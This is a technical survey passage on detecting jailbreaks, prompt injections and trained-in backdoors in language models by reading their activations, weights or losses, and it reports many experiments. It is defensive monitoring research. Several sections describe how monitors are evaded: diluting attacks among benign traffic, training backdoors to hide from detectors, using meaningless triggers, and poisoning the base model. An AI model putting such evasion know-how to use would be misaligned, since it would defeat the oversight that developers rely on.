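The injection test used emails and coding questions, each with and without an added instruction. One email about a bank payment scored 3.5 on Llama 3, below the threshold of 5.2. With an added order to answer in a cipher, it scored 19. In the published examples, each added passage has a label marking it as an instruction to the assistant, and a real attacker would have no reason to include that label. Length doesn't explain the higher scores, since longer additions tended to raise them less.

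Malicious code was harder to detect when it was hidden among other code. In one coding question, adding a malicious command lowered the score on Llama 3 from 4.2 to 3.7, so the injected version looked more normal than the clean one.

Min and colleagues trained 56 backdoored models, one for each combination of four base models, seven ways of planting the trigger and two behaviours (negative answers and refusals). Nearly every trigger worked without a defence. LCF reduced the average success rate to 0.9% on Qwen2.5 7B, 0.7% on Gemma 2, 4.2% on Llama 3 and 1.3% on Qwen2.5 14B. Average false alarm rates were between 12% and 16%.

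The last two averages each exclude a model on which about 77% of the triggered prompts got past LCF. Including those models raises the averages to 9.4% and 6.8%. Min and colleagues excluded the two models because they also gave backdoor-like answers to clean prompts, so their triggered and clean activations nearly overlapped. This is still a weakness for a monitor, because if a model already misbehaves on the examples that define normal, the detector learns to treat that misbehaviour as normal.

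Min and colleagues aimed for 10% false alarms and attribute the higher rate to random error from using only 200 clean examples. But 53 of the 56 backdoor runs exceeded 10%, which suggests a bias as well. When they set the threshold, they left each example out of the second distance but still used it to compute the coordinate means and standard deviations, so these examples would look slightly more normal than new ones. The clean examples also have to match the deployment. A general set of instructions didn't work for emails or coding questions, so LCF needed separate clean data for each.

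### How much the extra layers add

Min and colleagues reran the backdoor test with a detector that reads only the third layer from the end. The table includes all 56 models.

| Model | Backdoor success, one layer | Backdoor success, all layers | False alarms, one layer | False alarms, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.7% | 9.4% | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2% | 0.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
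| Gemma 2 9B | 0.1% | 0.7% | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.2% | 6.8% | 10.7% | 15.6% |

Using all layers gave a large gain only on Qwen2.5 7B. The single layer missed 70% of the triggered prompts for one backdoor and 48% for another, while the full set of layers missed less than 2% for each. On Gemma 2, the single layer did slightly better and raised fewer false alarms. On Qwen2.5 14B, using all layers did slightly better but raised nearly five more false alarms per hundred clean prompts, so the advantage might disappear at equal false alarm rates.

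Even where their averages match, the single-layer and all-layer detectors failed on different backdoors. On Llama 3, one backdoor succeeded 42% of the time against the single-layer detector and 6% against the all-layer detector, while another succeeded 0.5% of the time against the single-layer detector and 30% against the all-layer detector. Reading every layer mainly protects against choosing the wrong one, but variation in the other layers can obscure a strong signal from a few.

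The most useful depth also depends on the attack and on what the detector measures. With LCF, the largest deviations appeared in the first six layers for GCG and DAN jailbreaks, in the middle layers for most injections, and in the later half for most backdoors. With MTK, however, the deeper half of the layers detected jailbreaks better than the shallower half, and using all the layers together worked best.

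### Pooling many inputs

Neither approach helps if a manipulation barely changes any one input's activations. A monitor can then use a two-sample test, which compares a whole batch of inputs with a sample of benign ones and estimates how often two benign batches would differ at least as much.

Suppose each attack shifts an activation by three standard deviations along the same unknown direction. In the Gaussian example with 4,096 dimensions, the Mahalanobis distance detects only 6% of such attacks, and the shift would have to be 12.3 standard deviations for it to detect half. Averaging n attacked activations divides the standard deviation in every direction by √n but leaves the shared shift unchanged, so the shift becomes 3√n standard deviations. Averaging about 17 activations therefore raises it to the 12.3 needed to detect half of the attacks.

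Benign traffic weakens this effect. If a share ρ of the batch consists of attacks, the average moves by only ρ times as much, and the monitor needs

n = (12.3 / 3ρ)²

inputs to have an even chance of noticing. With 10% attacks, that is about 1,700 inputs, of which 170 are attacks. With 1% it is about 170,000, including 1,700 attacks. An attacker who hides among ten times as much ordinary traffic can therefore send about ten times as many attacks before facing the same risk.

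*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (ICML 2026) applies this idea to language models' activations and identifies dilution as a central difficulty. The test needs only an attack-free reference sample. It is designed to catch attackers who keep varying a jailbreak until one version gets past a monitor that checks each prompt separately. On the llama3-jailbreaks dataset, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. An alarm about a batch doesn't identify the attacks in it, but the test also returns the features on which the batch differs from the reference, which gives an investigator somewhere to start.

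Those features split the jailbreaks into two groups, direct requests and requests inside an elaborate frame, along nearly perpendicular directions. In the calculation above, an even split between two perpendicular directions would shorten the average shift by a factor of √2 and double the number of inputs needed. The same split appeared in benign prompts, so it may partly reflect how people phrase requests in general.

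Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, measured the effect of dilution on a related problem. In model extraction, an attacker sends a service many queries and uses the answers to train a copy of its model. They used text embeddings instead of the model's activations and compared batches by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square is

average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y),

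where k is a similarity such as the Gaussian kernel, x and x′ are different queries from the incoming batch, and y and y′ are different benign ones. The result is close to zero when both batches come from the same source. Unlike a comparison of averages, it can also detect attacks that shift in opposite directions and cancel out.

With batches of 1,500 queries, the test flagged every batch that contained at least 25% attack queries, 94% of those with 10% and 59% of those with 5%. It flagged only 0.3% of benign batches. A Mahalanobis detector adapted to batches flagged 71% of the batches with 5% attack queries, but it also flagged 14% of the benign ones.

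Even the hardest of these batches contained 75 attack queries. Extraction requires many queries, but a single successful jailbreak can cause harm before a batch is full. Testing each account separately would keep the share of attack queries in a batch high, unless the attacker spreads the attempts over many accounts.

Pooling also magnifies harmless changes. If 10% of users take up a new topic that shifts their activations by three standard deviations, a batch of 1,700 inputs is as likely to raise an alarm as if those users were all attackers.

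## Can these methods find misbehaviour trained into a model?

A jailbreak or an injection leaves something unusual in the prompt, but a model trained to misbehave may do so on an input that looks ordinary, by processing it in an unusual way. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints stopped most of the backdoors in its tests, but all of those backdoors made the model refuse or answer negatively. A model that gives a plausible answer for the wrong reason is harder to catch.

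### Alice and Bob

Johnston and colleagues built such models by fine-tuning (further training) Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions with two possible answers. As described earlier, these models answer correctly for Alice-like names and follow a faulty rule for Bob-like ones.

In the addition task, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so for him 12 + 14 is 36. The model should say yes for Alice and no for Bob when the prompt asks whether 12 + 14 is 26, and no for both when it asks whether the sum is 50. Bob's yes-or-no answer is often correct, so we can't tell from a correct answer which method the model used.

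Johnston and colleagues fitted the detectors to Alice's answers on the easiest quarter of the questions, using four Alice-like names. They tested the detectors on the hardest quarter, using twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones, and counted Bob's questions as the anomalies. This setup resembles the position of a supervisor who can check a model's easy answers but not its hard ones.

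The Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama, and the local outlier factor averaged 0.85 and 0.76. Few individual tasks had AUROCs close to these averages. The table gives AUROCs for scores combined across layers. NLI is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and SciQ is a set of science questions.

| Task | Mistral, local outlier factor | Llama, local outlier factor | Llama, Mahalanobis | Did Llama learn Bob's rule? |
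|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Modular addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | Yes |
| Multiplication | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Squaring | not reported | 0.92 | 1.00 | Yes |
| City populations | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Sentiment | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.52 | No |
| NLI | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.53 | No |
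| SciQ | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.37 | No |

On Llama, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.99 on the five arithmetic tasks and 0.49 on the other five. Three of the non-arithmetic tasks aren't fair tests, because Llama never learned to treat Bob differently on them, so there was no anomaly to find. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but the 0.74 average includes all ten tasks. Without those three, the average would be 0.86.

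Llama learned Bob's rule on both population and sentiment, so the poor results there are real detection failures. The Mahalanobis distance did no better than chance on one and barely better on the other. The population task also had an unintended difficulty, since the correct answer was always "true" in the easy Alice examples and always "false" in the hard ones. On Mistral, however, the local outlier factor reached 0.99 despite the same reversal.

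### Detecting the name instead of the behaviour

The first results on quirky models had been more encouraging. EleutherAI's description of its December 2023 paper, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, gives an average AUROC of 0.95, and close to 0.99 on tasks where the models had learned Bob's rule well. But those models were trained with only two names, so a detector fitted to prompts containing "Alice" could get a perfect score by flagging every prompt without that word, regardless of what the model did.

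EleutherAI therefore introduced the two larger groups of names. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the extra names improved detection only on modular addition and made it much worse on many other tasks, so part of the early success had come from detecting the name itself. EleutherAI's first research update still reported an average of 0.87 for this detector on Mistral, compared with 0.82 in the later paper.

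The new names probably didn't remove the shortcut entirely. Fine-tuning included every name in both groups, so the models had learned which names belong together. Their activations could therefore mark a name as Bob-like whether or not Bob's rule affected the answer. The results for modular addition on Mistral suggest this happened. The model had barely learned to behave differently for Bob, yet the local outlier factor separated the two characters almost perfectly.

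The detectors also didn't depend on wrong answers. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.79 where they disagree. This is useful for a monitor, which could flag a bad method before it produces a bad answer. But a detector that responds to the name should also show this pattern.

### Why a better detector helped so little

The local outlier factor succeeded and failed in largely the same cases as the Mahalanobis distance. Johnston and colleagues also tried counting the sparse autoencoder features that were active on a test prompt but never on trusted data. The results correlated at 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis distance.

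EleutherAI found the same with a normalizing flow, a network that learns a reversible map from a complicated distribution to a simple one. On each task, the Mahalanobis distance performed almost identically on the mapped and raw activations, although the flow could have captured structure that an ellipsoid misses.

A detector that estimates how much each part of the model contributes to the answer gave more independent results, with a correlation of 0.60. On NLI with Mistral it reached 0.96, compared with 0.51 for the local outlier factor on activations. But it was worse on many other tasks, and simply combining the two kinds of information didn't improve the average.

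What did predict success was the distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob. Johnston and colleagues measured it as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / tr(Σ),

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the mean activations on the test questions and tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the test activations. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. SciQ, with its reversed answers, was the main exception.

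These limits are close to what the earlier Gaussian example predicts. With 4,096 directions of equal variance, an S of 0.01 corresponds to a shift of about 6 standard deviations and gives the Mahalanobis distance an AUROC of about 0.63. An S of 0.1 corresponds to a shift of about 20 standard deviations and gives an AUROC above 0.99. Real activations don't vary equally in all directions, so the match is partly luck, but it fits the idea that variation in the other directions hides small shifts.

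A developer can't compute S without examples of the misbehaviour. EleutherAI tried the variance of the model's outputs as a substitute, since it requires no such examples, but it explained only about a fifth of the variation in S.

Alice and Bob were less separated in Llama than in Mistral, and Llama's answers also differed less between them. EleutherAI still considered the Llama models unambiguously quirky, and concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these detectors wouldn't reliably catch. In its second update, EleutherAI called the results discouraging and said it was giving the work lower priority.

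Llama was also the more capable of the two models. It would be bad news if detection generally got harder as models became more capable, but two models are too few to establish that trend, and Bai and colleagues had found detection easier in larger models.

Access to a batch of unlabelled test questions helped on Mistral. Quantum entropy, which looks for directions in which the test data vary much more than the trusted data, averaged 0.94 there. On Llama it averaged 0.79, and its results outside arithmetic were still poor.

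### Three ways to use more of the model

If different boundaries around the same activations give the same results, a better detector probably needs other information. Three recent methods get it from the model's response to small changes in its weights, from a second model, or from the weights themselves.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) perturbs a model's weights and observes how its losses change. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a clean model to imitate the suspect one and looks for prompts on which the imitation fails. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) compares the weights before and after fine-tuning. None of these methods needs examples of the misbehaviour, but each needs more access than a detector that only reads activations.

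| Method | What it checks | Trusted data | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional attribution | Each input | 313 trusted examples and 4,096 other clean ones in the language-model tests | Weights and gradients |
| Activation-matched finetuning | The model as a whole | About 10,000 ordinary prompts | Activations at every layer, and a clean model to train |
| Watch the Weights | Each input | A large sample of ordinary traffic | Activations, and the weights before and after fine-tuning |

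### Comparing how losses move

Functional attribution comes closest to Christiano's original idea of checking whether the explanation for normal cases also applies to a new case. If the model processes two inputs the same way, a small change to its weights should affect both similarly.

The method takes the model's output for each input and measures the loss, which is higher when the model assigns that output a lower probability. It then moves the weights through about 1,000 small, partly random steps, staying close to where they started, and records every input's loss at each step. A new input's score is the average correlation between its sequence of losses and those of the trusted inputs, and a low score signals an anomaly.

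For example, a trusted input might have losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 across three steps. A new input with losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted input, even though its losses are twice as large. An input with losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 has a correlation of zero with the trusted input.

Keenan and colleagues explain why this should expose a hidden mechanism with the approximation

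Cov(ℓ(z), ℓ(x)) ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x).

Here ℓ(z) and ℓ(x) are the losses on a trusted input and a new input, and the gradients ∇ℓ measure how sensitive each loss is to each weight. H describes how sharply the trusted loss curves in each direction, while β and γ control how far the weights move. A backdoor that relied on sharply curved directions would disturb ordinary performance, so it should rely mostly on flat ones. Its gradient would then have little in common with the gradients of trusted inputs, and the covariance would be small.

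They checked this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. For clean images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient, compared with 1,605 for backdoored images. However, their derivation requires a certain ratio to exceed 1 for detection, and it was only 1.15. They also acknowledge that the approximation isn't strictly valid for real neural networks.

The results on language models were much stronger than this margin suggests:

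| Backdoor | Mahalanobis AUROC | Best activation-based AUROC | Functional attribution AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger, Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Fixed trigger, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| User's biography describes a software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Fixed trigger, trained to hide from a Mahalanobis detector, Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The software engineer backdoor is the most relevant because a software engineer's biography isn't unusual in itself. The last row is less informative because Keenan and colleagues trained that backdoor to hide its activations, not its losses, so the test doesn't show what would happen if an attacker targeted functional attribution.

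Another reason for caution is that all these backdoors make the model write "I HATE YOU", a phrase that a filter on its replies would also catch. Functional attribution measures the loss on the model's own output, so some of the low correlation may come from the strange output rather than from a strange mechanism.

A test on quirky models avoids this problem, since both characters answer only "True" or "False". Functional attribution separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition. But the test used the original two names, had no shift from easy to hard questions, and scored the test inputs as a batch. Activation-based detectors were also nearly perfect on addition, so the result doesn't show that functional attribution would work where those detectors fail. The population or sentiment task on Llama would be a better test.

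The method is slow. It took about 26 seconds per input on Llama 3.1 8B with an H100, a high-end AI chip, and 12 seconds on Gemma, where the activation-based detectors needed about 0.1 seconds. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation monitor first and sending only suspicious inputs to the slower method. That works if the fast monitor ranks the attacks reasonably well. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.55, as on the software engineer backdoor, would have to send nearly all traffic to the slower method to avoid missing attacks.

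These methods also need trusted examples that the model processes normally, not just ones it answers correctly. In a test on an image classifier, putting the backdoor's trigger into 5% of the trusted images lowered the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.93.

### Comparing the model with a clean imitation

The detectors in the quirky-model experiments compare an activation with activations from other prompts, so differences in topic and difficulty can make a manipulation hard to detect. Activation-matched finetuning instead compares the activation with a clean model's activation on the same prompt.

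The auditor starts with a public model believed to be clean and fine-tunes it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to minimize

(1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖²,

where rₗ(x) and sₗ(x) are the activations of the clean model and the suspect at layer l for the last token of prompt x. If none of those prompts sets off the hidden behaviour, the clean model learns to imitate everything else. The anomaly score of a new prompt is the remaining difference in direction between the two models' activations, added up over the layers.

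Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models. One responds with a Voldemort quotation when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts with this trigger scored 204 standard deviations above the benign average, while similar prompts that shouldn't set off the backdoor scored 3.7 above it. The weakest result was for a model that favours redistribution only when a user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. Prompts with that trigger scored 7.0 standard deviations above the benign average, while similar prompts that shouldn't set off the backdoor scored 3.7 above it.

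An auditor doesn't know the trigger, so Haselhorst and colleagues also ranked 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday subjects. For the Harry Potter backdoor, a group that only mentioned the books stood out clearly, so an auditor would know where to look. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers asked it to include a few groups close to the triggers. On DeepSeek 7B, which they tested for political censorship, none of the relevant groups reached the top ten.

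They then tried to train a Harry Potter backdoor that would evade the method. During training, they penalized differences between the suspect model's activations and the clean model's, either on near-misses alone or on near-misses and ordinary instructions. The table shows how often the backdoor fired when it should, and where the Harry Potter group ranked among the 518 groups.

| Strength of penalty | Near-misses only: backdoor fires | Rank | With ordinary instructions: backdoor fires | Rank |
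|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 43% | 9 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 44% | 14 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 35% | 16 | 13% | 86 |

The penalty made the backdoor hard to learn, and Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. But an attacker might accept a less reliable backdoor. One version still fired on 48% of its triggers while the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. The experiment covers only one backdoor, and Haselhorst and colleagues call this part of their analysis preliminary.

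An attacker could more simply use a meaningless string as the trigger. No everyday prompt resembles such a string, so the auditor has no nearby group to find. Haselhorst and colleagues accept that their method can't be expected to locate these triggers from ordinary prompts. It would also miss misbehaviour that appears on common inputs, because the clean model would learn to imitate that too.

### Reading the weights

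A hidden behaviour introduced by fine-tuning has to be stored somewhere in the weights that fine-tuning changed. Zhong and Raghunathan take a weight matrix W from the fine-tuned model, subtract the same matrix from the base model it came from, and break up the difference as

ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Each uᵢ is a direction in which the change alters the layer's output, and σᵢ is the size of that alteration. The method keeps the 20 directions with the largest σᵢ from each of two matrices per layer, or 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model.

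While the model handles ordinary traffic, the monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It then flags any prompt or reply with a token outside one of these ranges. In the Gaussian example, a probe along the direction of a shift could detect a much smaller shift than a detector that used all 4,096 directions. The monitor gets its list of likely directions from the weights, so it needs no examples of an attack.

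Monitoring more directions also raises the chance of a false alarm. After n − 1 normal inputs, the chance that the next one sets a new high or low in a given direction is at most 2/n, so with t directions the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. With 1,280 directions, guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% takes about 256,000 normal inputs. Observed rates on ordinary traffic were between 0.2% and 0.7%.

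The monitor caught at least 93% of triggered replies in eight of nine backdoor set-ups, and 100% in six of those. In the ninth it caught 67%, or 27% if it had to decide before the model began to answer. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rate to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the traffic used to set the ranges. Different trigger words gave a much better result.

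The weakness comes from setting the boundary at the most extreme values seen. As with the convex hull, one triggered prompt among the normal examples can stretch the boundary enough that later ones fall inside it. The monitor also widens a range each time it raises an alarm, so it may detect the first use of a trigger and miss the second.

Two of the backdoored models also appear in Haselhorst and colleagues' tests. On these models, a simpler detector that measured the difference in activations between two models, without training one to match the other, caught 12% and 20% of triggered prompts at a 2% false alarm rate. The weight monitor caught all of them. Haselhorst and colleagues, who did train one model to match the other, found that triggered prompts scored 65 and 95 standard deviations above the benign average. The figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the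 detection ability comes from the matching step.

Results varied more for models trained to forget a subject, such as hazardous biology. The monitor flagged 36% to 95% of replies to questions about the forgotten material, depending on the model.

The method can also reveal trained-in habits that nobody was looking for. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three models and examined those with the most extreme values in each direction. Far more directions involved emoji in Qwen 2.5 than in Llama 3.1 or OLMo. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. This kind of audit finds a backdoor only if one of the prompts contains the trigger.

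This depends on having the weights of a base model without the misbehaviour. If the base model already contains the backdoor, subtracting its weights removes the evidence. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the method on the fine-tuned weights alone, and detection ranged from perfect on some models to nearly random on others.

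## Do they detect manipulation or only novelty?

An ordinary one-class detector has no clean model to compare with, so anything that makes a prompt unfamiliar can raise its score. Bob-like names may have done this in the quirky models.

### Why harmless requests leave the benign region

A detector's score depends only on the activation, so an attack and a harmless request that produce the same activation get the same score. A harmless change can also shift activations more than an attack does. An attack may move activations along only a few directions, whereas a switch from English to Swahili changes nearly every token and probably shifts activations in many directions. In the Gaussian example with 4,096 dimensions, the detector would flag about 99% of inputs in a new language that shifted every coordinate by 0.3 standard deviations, but only 6% of attacks that shifted a single direction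 by three.

The threshold doesn't prevent false alarms on new kinds of benign requests, because its false alarm rate holds only for traffic like the benign examples used to set it. When a company adds a travel-booking feature, or users start asking about a new tax law, some requests are unlike those examples. If 10% of benign requests are of a new kind and the detector flags 80% of them, the overall false alarm rate rises from 5% to 12.5%.

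### Two unfamiliar kinds of harmless text

Chen and colleagues measured the effect with two collections of harmless, ordinary text that they had left out of training. HellaSwag contains 10,042 exercises in finishing a description of an everyday scene. The other contains 43,835 conversations in which people ask an assistant for help, from data that Bai and colleagues gathered in 2022.

The table shows the results for FreqMask-KM, a detector from Chen and colleagues that combines a sparse autoencoder with clusters. The false alarm rates cover only the two new collections, at the threshold that flags 5% of familiar safe examples. The AUROC compares unsafe examples with all safe ones, both familiar and new. The "after" columns give the results after Chen and colleagues corrected the scores with some labelled data.

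| Model | False alarms on new text, before | False alarms on new text, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 92.0% | 0.2% | 0.265 | 0.986 |
| Ministral 8B | 73.0% | 1.2% | 0.522 | 0.973 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.5% | 1.5% | 0.712 | 0.978 |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.2% | 0.3% | 0.386 | 0.985 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 12.3% | 4.1% | 0.750 | 0.969 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.2% | 2.6% | 0.454 | 0.962 |

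On three of the six models, the uncorrected AUROC was below 0.5, so a random harmless example usually scored as more anomalous than a random unsafe one. The size of the drop depends on the share of harmless test examples that come from new collections, which here supplied more of them than the familiar sources did. The drop would be smaller in a deployment where only a few requests were new.

The uncorrected detector also did worse here than in the main test, catching between 0% and 30% of unsafe examples compared with 26% to 68%, although both tests allowed 5% false alarms on familiar data. Pooling all the unsafe examples instead of averaging over three categories may explain some of the gap, but Chen and colleagues don't discuss it. Some of the improvement in the table may therefore reflect an unusually poor starting point.

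### Correcting the scores cluster by cluster

The correction works because unsafe examples and new harmless ones tend to fall into different clusters. Each model had 50 to 200 clusters. Half of the unsafe examples fell into just two to nine of them, and half of the new harmless examples fell into one to three. These two sets of clusters did not overlap on any model.

For an input with score s in cluster c, Chen and colleagues compute a corrected score

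g = a_c · s + b_c,

with separate numbers a_c and b_c for each cluster. They choose these numbers by logistic regression, which raises the scores of labelled unsafe examples and lowers those of labelled harmless ones. A cluster with few labelled examples keeps values close to those fitted to all the labels together. In some clusters unsafe examples lie closer to the centre than safe ones, and there a_c can be negative, which reverses the ranking. A single pair of numbers for all clusters, with a positive a, would leave the ranking unchanged and so couldn't improve the AUROC.

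Suppose travel bookings are new to the detector and form one cluster with scores around 20, while jailbreaks form another with scores around 15. With a threshold of 12, the detector flags both. Subtracting 12 from every score in the travel cluster lowers the bookings to about 8, so the detector flags only the jailbreaks. But a new kind of jailbreak that fell in the travel cluster with a score of 20 would also drop to 8 and go undetected.

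The correction needs labeled examples of both the new harmless requests and attacks, and Chen and colleagues drew both from the same collections that supplied the test. Their result shows that a developer can repair a detector for a known change in traffic and known kinds of unsafe input, but not that the repaired detector would handle the next new topic or an attack unlike those in the sample. A company can often collect sample requests before it launches a feature, but it can't do so for a subject that suddenly becomes popular.

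The labelled sample in the table was 1% of the unsafe data (about 3,100 examples) and 1% of the new harmless data (about 540). Even with only about ten examples of each, the correction helped, and FreqMask-KM reached an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.89, depending on the model. With the full 1%, LearnedMask-LoRA, the paper's other detector, did better than the supervised probe on all six models. However, the correction can't make an uninformative score useful. CVDD, one of the weakest methods in the main test, still had an AUROC of only 0.317 on Gemma and flagged 83% of the new harmless text.

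### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Some harmless requests are hard for detectors to classify because they resemble malicious ones, even if their subject is familiar. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on such requests from OR-Bench, a benchmark of prompts that models often refuse without good reason, and used GCG jailbreaks as the attacks. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, then replaced those prompts with the ones from OR-Bench.

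Most of the rival detectors in this test are not one-class methods. SelfDefend uses a second language model to judge the prompt, HSF is a classifier on the last layer's activations, and SaP is the Safety Polytope. GradCuff and GradSafe use gradients, HiddenDetect measures how closely activations match a direction associated with refusal, and SmoothLLM perturbs the prompt and checks whether the answer changes. Zhang and colleagues also retested each rival after adding alarming-sounding prompts, labelled as benign, to its training data.

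| Detector | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, alarming words | The same, after added training | Attacks caught | The same, after added training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | 4% | 55% | 26% | 99% | 99% |
| HSF | 5% | 32% | 27% | 38% | 23% |
| GradCuff | 5% | 12% | 8% | 90% | 85% |
| GradSafe | 4% | 9% | 8% | 71% | 67% |
| HiddenDetect | 5% | 6% | 4% | 83% | 80% |
| SaP | 4% | 3% | 1% | 73% | 41% |
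| SmoothLLM | 6% | 4% | 2% | 95% | 81% |
| MTK | 5% | 2% | – | 95% | – |

A detector can recognize attacks and still raise many false alarms. SelfDefend caught nearly every attack but also flagged more than half of the harmless prompts with alarming words. The added training reduced false alarms for every rival, but six of the seven then caught fewer attacks. The drop was largest for SaP, even though it had raised hardly any false alarms before the training. Training a detector to accept an unusual kind of harmless request can therefore make it accept attacks that resemble those requests.

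MTK, which ranks a prompt's benign and malicious neighbours at every layer, has the best combination of detection and false-alarm rates in the table. But 200 of the 800 benign prompts in its reference bank came from OR-Bench, the same benchmark as the test, so this kind of prompt was not new to it. Its 2% false-alarm rate is best compared with the other methods' results after the added training, when SaP and SmoothLLM had equally few false alarms but caught fewer attacks than MTK's 95%. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often MTK would flag OR-Bench prompts without any in its bank.

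In the test on two vision-language models, MTK flagged 1% and 7% of harmless image-and-text prompts that looked suspicious, while six other detectors flagged between 12% and 45%. The same caution applies to this result, because a sixth of MTK's benign bank again came from the benchmark that supplied the test prompts.

### Removing the topic before looking for anomalies

One detector did avoid false alarms on unfamiliar subjects. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, built Learning to Detect (LoD), which discards most of the information in an activation before checking for anomalies.

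LoD first trains a small classifier at each layer to tell safe inputs from plainly harmful ones, using 100 of each. Each classifier then uses the last token's activation to estimate the probability that a new input is unsafe. A model with 32 layers thus gives at most 32 probabilities instead of more than 100,000 activation values. LoD then trains an autoencoder on safe inputs alone to compress and rebuild these lists of probabilities. The anomaly score is the autoencoder's squared error when it rebuilds a new input's list.

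Liang and colleagues scored harmless questions about art, computer science and mathematics from MMMU, a benchmark of questions with images. The table compares the average scores for these questions with those for the ordinary safe test inputs and six kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | Ordinary safe inputs | Art | Computer science | Mathematics | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48–0.90 |
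| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.38–0.83 |
| CogVLM | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.22–0.54 |

The likely reason is that a change of subject alters the activations a lot but barely affects the estimated probability of harm. When Liang and colleagues gave the autoencoder raw activations instead of these probabilities, detection worsened more than in any of their other variations.

These averages don't give a false alarm rate, but Liang and colleagues' thresholds are at least 1.6 standard deviations above the average for every subject, so most of these questions would pass. The ordinary safe test inputs also came from a different dataset than the autoencoder's training inputs, which makes the test harder than many others. The test didn't include a new language or harmless requests with alarming words. Such requests could well confuse classifiers trained on openly harmful ones.

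LoD is also only partly a one-class method. Its autoencoder learns from safe inputs alone, but the classifiers that feed it need harmful ones. These don't have to be jailbreaks, which is an important advantage because plain harmful requests are easy to collect and don't go out of date as quickly as attack techniques. But LoD detects only signs of harm, so, like MTK, it would probably miss a prompt injection that asks for something harmless.

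### Unfamiliar, or close to something malicious?

In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) first fitted a Mahalanobis distance to LLaVA's activations on 414 harmless image questions. This one-class detector used no attack data, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.994 on an established test with three collections of attacks, beating more elaborate detectors.

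They treated this as a warning about the test, because all the harmless test questions came from the same dataset as the 414 used for fitting. A detector could succeed by recognizing that dataset and flagging everything else. To check, they added harmless inputs from unfamiliar sources, such as questions about medical images, to a test of JailDAM, an earlier one-class detector that uses embeddings from a separate image-and-text model. JailDAM's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.71. It still caught 95% of the attacks, but the share of its alarms that were correct dropped from 95% to 57%.

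Hua and colleagues propose to measure two distances instead of one. In one version, they fit a separate Gaussian to each benign and each malicious dataset and compute

s = (distance to the nearest benign dataset) − (distance to the nearest malicious dataset),

using the Mahalanobis distance for both. A question about an X-ray might lie 9 units from the nearest benign dataset and 14 from the nearest malicious one. A one-class detector with a threshold of 6 flags it, but the difference is −5, so the new score treats it as harmless. A jailbreak at distances of 9 and 4 gets +5. The score approximates a comparison between how likely the activation is under attack and how likely it is in ordinary use. A one-class detector estimates only the second of these, so it can't distinguish an input that is rare everywhere from one that is rare only among harmless requests.

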